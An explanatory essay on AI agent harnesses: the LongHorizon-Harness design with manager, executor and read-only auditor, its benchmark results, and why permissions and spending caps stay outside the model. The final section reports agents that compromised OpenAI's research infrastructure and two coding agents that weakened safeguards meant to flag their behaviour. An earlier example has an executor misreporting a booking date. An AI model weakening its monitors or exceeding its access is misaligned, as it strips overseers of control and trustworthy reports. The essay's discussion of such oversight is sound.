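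LongHorizon-Harness, which Ma and colleagues at Alibaba introduced in August 2026, is a test of how much a harness can add to a complete, modern agent. It leaves that agent's own loop alone and puts three roles around it:

```
state = the task's requirements, all marked "pending"
repeat at most 25 times:
    state, decision, subtask = manager(task, state, audits)
    if decision is DONE, BLOCKED or ASK:
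        return to the user
    report = executor(task, state, subtask)
    audit  = auditor(task, state, subtask, report)
    audits = audits + audit
```

The manager keeps a record of requirements, files and facts, but can't see or control the computer. It writes a subtask with a definition of success. The executor, which can be Claude Code or Codex, starts with an empty history and does only that subtask. The auditor then inspects the result with read-only tools. The manager marks a requirement complete only if the auditor confirms it.

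In the Leeds booking, the executor might report that it has booked the boathouse for 14 March. The auditor would open the booking page, see that the date is 3 April, and report the mismatch. The requirement would stay open, and the manager would write a new subtask to correct the date before any subtask to email the guests.

All three roles normally use the same model. This arrangement helps even though earlier experiments found that models are poor at reviewing their own answers and at locating mistakes in long records. The auditor only has to compare a short list of criteria with the current state of the computer. It doesn't have to find the moment when a run went wrong, and it never reads the reasoning that misled the executor.

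One WeaveBench task shows what the separate record adds. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus was analyzing a video call when a dialog box stopped responding. In Claude Code alone, it recognized the problem but kept returning to the same box for more than 400 steps. With LongHorizon-Harness, the record listed the failed interaction and the evidence still missing. The next executor, which had no history of clicking on that box, collected the evidence another way. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

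These are the results for complete tasks:

| Test and model | Without the added harness | With it |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The Terminal-Bench result is the most convincing. Both runs used the same model inside Claude Code, and adding LongHorizon-Harness removed about a quarter of the failures while using 24% fewer tokens. The WeaveBench comparison is also well matched, but the harness used 2.3 times as many tokens there, so some of the gain might have come from letting the agent work longer.

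The OSWorld comparisons are weaker evidence because they changed how the agent acts as well as how it keeps its record. The baseline performed one screen action at a time, while LongHorizon-Harness could also hand work to an executor with a command line. The way an agent acts can affect results by itself. On the full test, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks with single actions and 18.2% when it could send actions in batches. The Opus gain in the table is also only five tasks, from 7 of 34 to 12.

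The benefit was smallest, and sometimes negative, on short analytical tasks. If a model can't solve an equation, the auditor may detect the wrong answer, but the next executor can't solve it either.

### Why one score can't divide the credit

Ma and colleagues also tested two models with and without the added harness on 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games. The average scores, out of 1, were:

| Model | Claude Code | LongHorizon-Harness |
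|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0.524 | 0.733 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.680 | 0.809 |

Going from the weakest combination of harness and model to the strongest adds 0.285. Changing the harness first adds 0.209, or 73% of the total, while changing it after the model adds only 0.129, or 45%. The harness's share depends on the order because the two improvements partly fix the same failures.

Token use also depended on the combination of model and harness. The added harness cut Opus's average from 16.5 million to 11.1 million tokens per task, but raised Qwen's from 10.7 million to 34.3 million. Opus usually satisfied a subtask in fewer rounds, while Qwen needed more repairs. Qwen with the added harness outscored Opus in plain Claude Code, but used about twice as many tokens.

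A published score usually covers only one cell of such a table. METR, for example, chooses a suitable harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the resulting time horizon measures the model and harness together, so a trend in time horizons includes progress in both.

Scores can also depend on less visible conditions, such as account permissions. Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 51.8% on WeaveBench in Claude Code, while Opus 4.7 scored 41.2% in the same harness. This gap doesn't show that Qwen is the stronger model, because Ma and colleagues gave Qwen administrator rights on the test machine, whereas the official Opus run used an ordinary account. When they tested both models themselves on the 17 game tasks, Opus was clearly ahead.

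A fairer experiment would run every model in every harness, with the same permissions, tools and budget. Even then, the model with the best average across four harnesses might not be the best choice for a given company, which needs a combination of model and harness that works on its own tasks at a price it can accept.

### Should harnesses stay thin?

Some developers argue for a thin harness, which provides the loop, the tools and a few limits, and leaves the planning to the model. The history of planning frameworks supports their argument. AutoGPT required a plan and a criticism in every reply, and later frameworks added prompts for reflection and for dividing a task into a graph. Training has since taught models much of this, as it did for Operator. Code written to compensate for a model's weakness can become an obstacle once the model improves. For instance, a harness that sets the order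 of the subtasks in advance prevents the model from choosing a better one.

Bolin's account of Codex supports this view, since the agent handles long runs without a separate planning program. OpenAI's safety tests also support it, since a separate check on actions helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal but the newer Astra only a little.

The opposing argument is that long tasks need a record, checks and ways to recover that don't depend on the model's latest reply. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harness, not the model, often limits the length of task an agent can complete. LongHorizon-Harness and the recovery experiments with AgentRewind support this conclusion, since each improved a capable model's performance without retraining it. The interventions at OpenAI are also consistent with it, although a researcher who steps in may supply knowledge that no harness has.

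Most of the evidence for elaborate harnesses comes from people who built one, and they tend to publish designs that worked. The success of Codex shows that a simple loop is enough for a great deal of work, but the same model might do better with a more elaborate harness. Chen and colleagues treat the division between model and harness as an open measurement problem, and acknowledge that their survey under-represents companies' unpublished engineering work.

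The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In LongHorizon-Harness, a model chooses each subtask and another call to the model carries it out. The framework has no planning algorithm, and its code mainly controls what information each call receives and which claims enter the record, so it is compatible with letting the model plan freely. The evidence is strongest for code that preserves facts and tests results, and weakest for code that makes planning decisions in place of a capable model.

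Anthropic describes the same division in its own work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The model did all the planning, but a person controlled the step that would affect a live system.

Since the value of a component depends on the model, developers should retest each component whenever the model changes. The simplest way is to switch it off and rerun a set of their own tasks several times. If the success rate, cost and number of serious mistakes stay the same without an auditor or a planning prompt, the harness probably no longer needs it. This test wouldn't justify removing a spending cap, though, because a cap that no test run reached may still be needed when a later run goes badly.

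### What has to stay outside the model

Permissions can't move into a model, however well it behaves. A model can decide not to delete a database, but only the database or the harness can make the deletion impossible. Suppose a model respects a restriction 99.99% of the time, and a company's agents meet that restriction 10,000 times a year. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one is

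$$1-0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why an agent shouldn't control its own restrictions. On July 20, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then later restored it with tighter restrictions. EconoTimes also describes an October incident report about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior.

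Enforcing a spending cap requires information that a model doesn't have, such as what other agents on the same budget are spending, or what a cloud provider will charge for a computer the agent rented an hour ago. A good model may use a running total to choose cheaper actions, but the harness has to put that total in the prompt.

Records of external effects have to outlast the model's context. If the computer running the Leeds agent crashes just after sending the deposit, the model never receives the result and can't recover it by reasoning in the next run. If the harness saved the payment with its idempotency key, the next run can find the entry that has no outcome and look up that payment.
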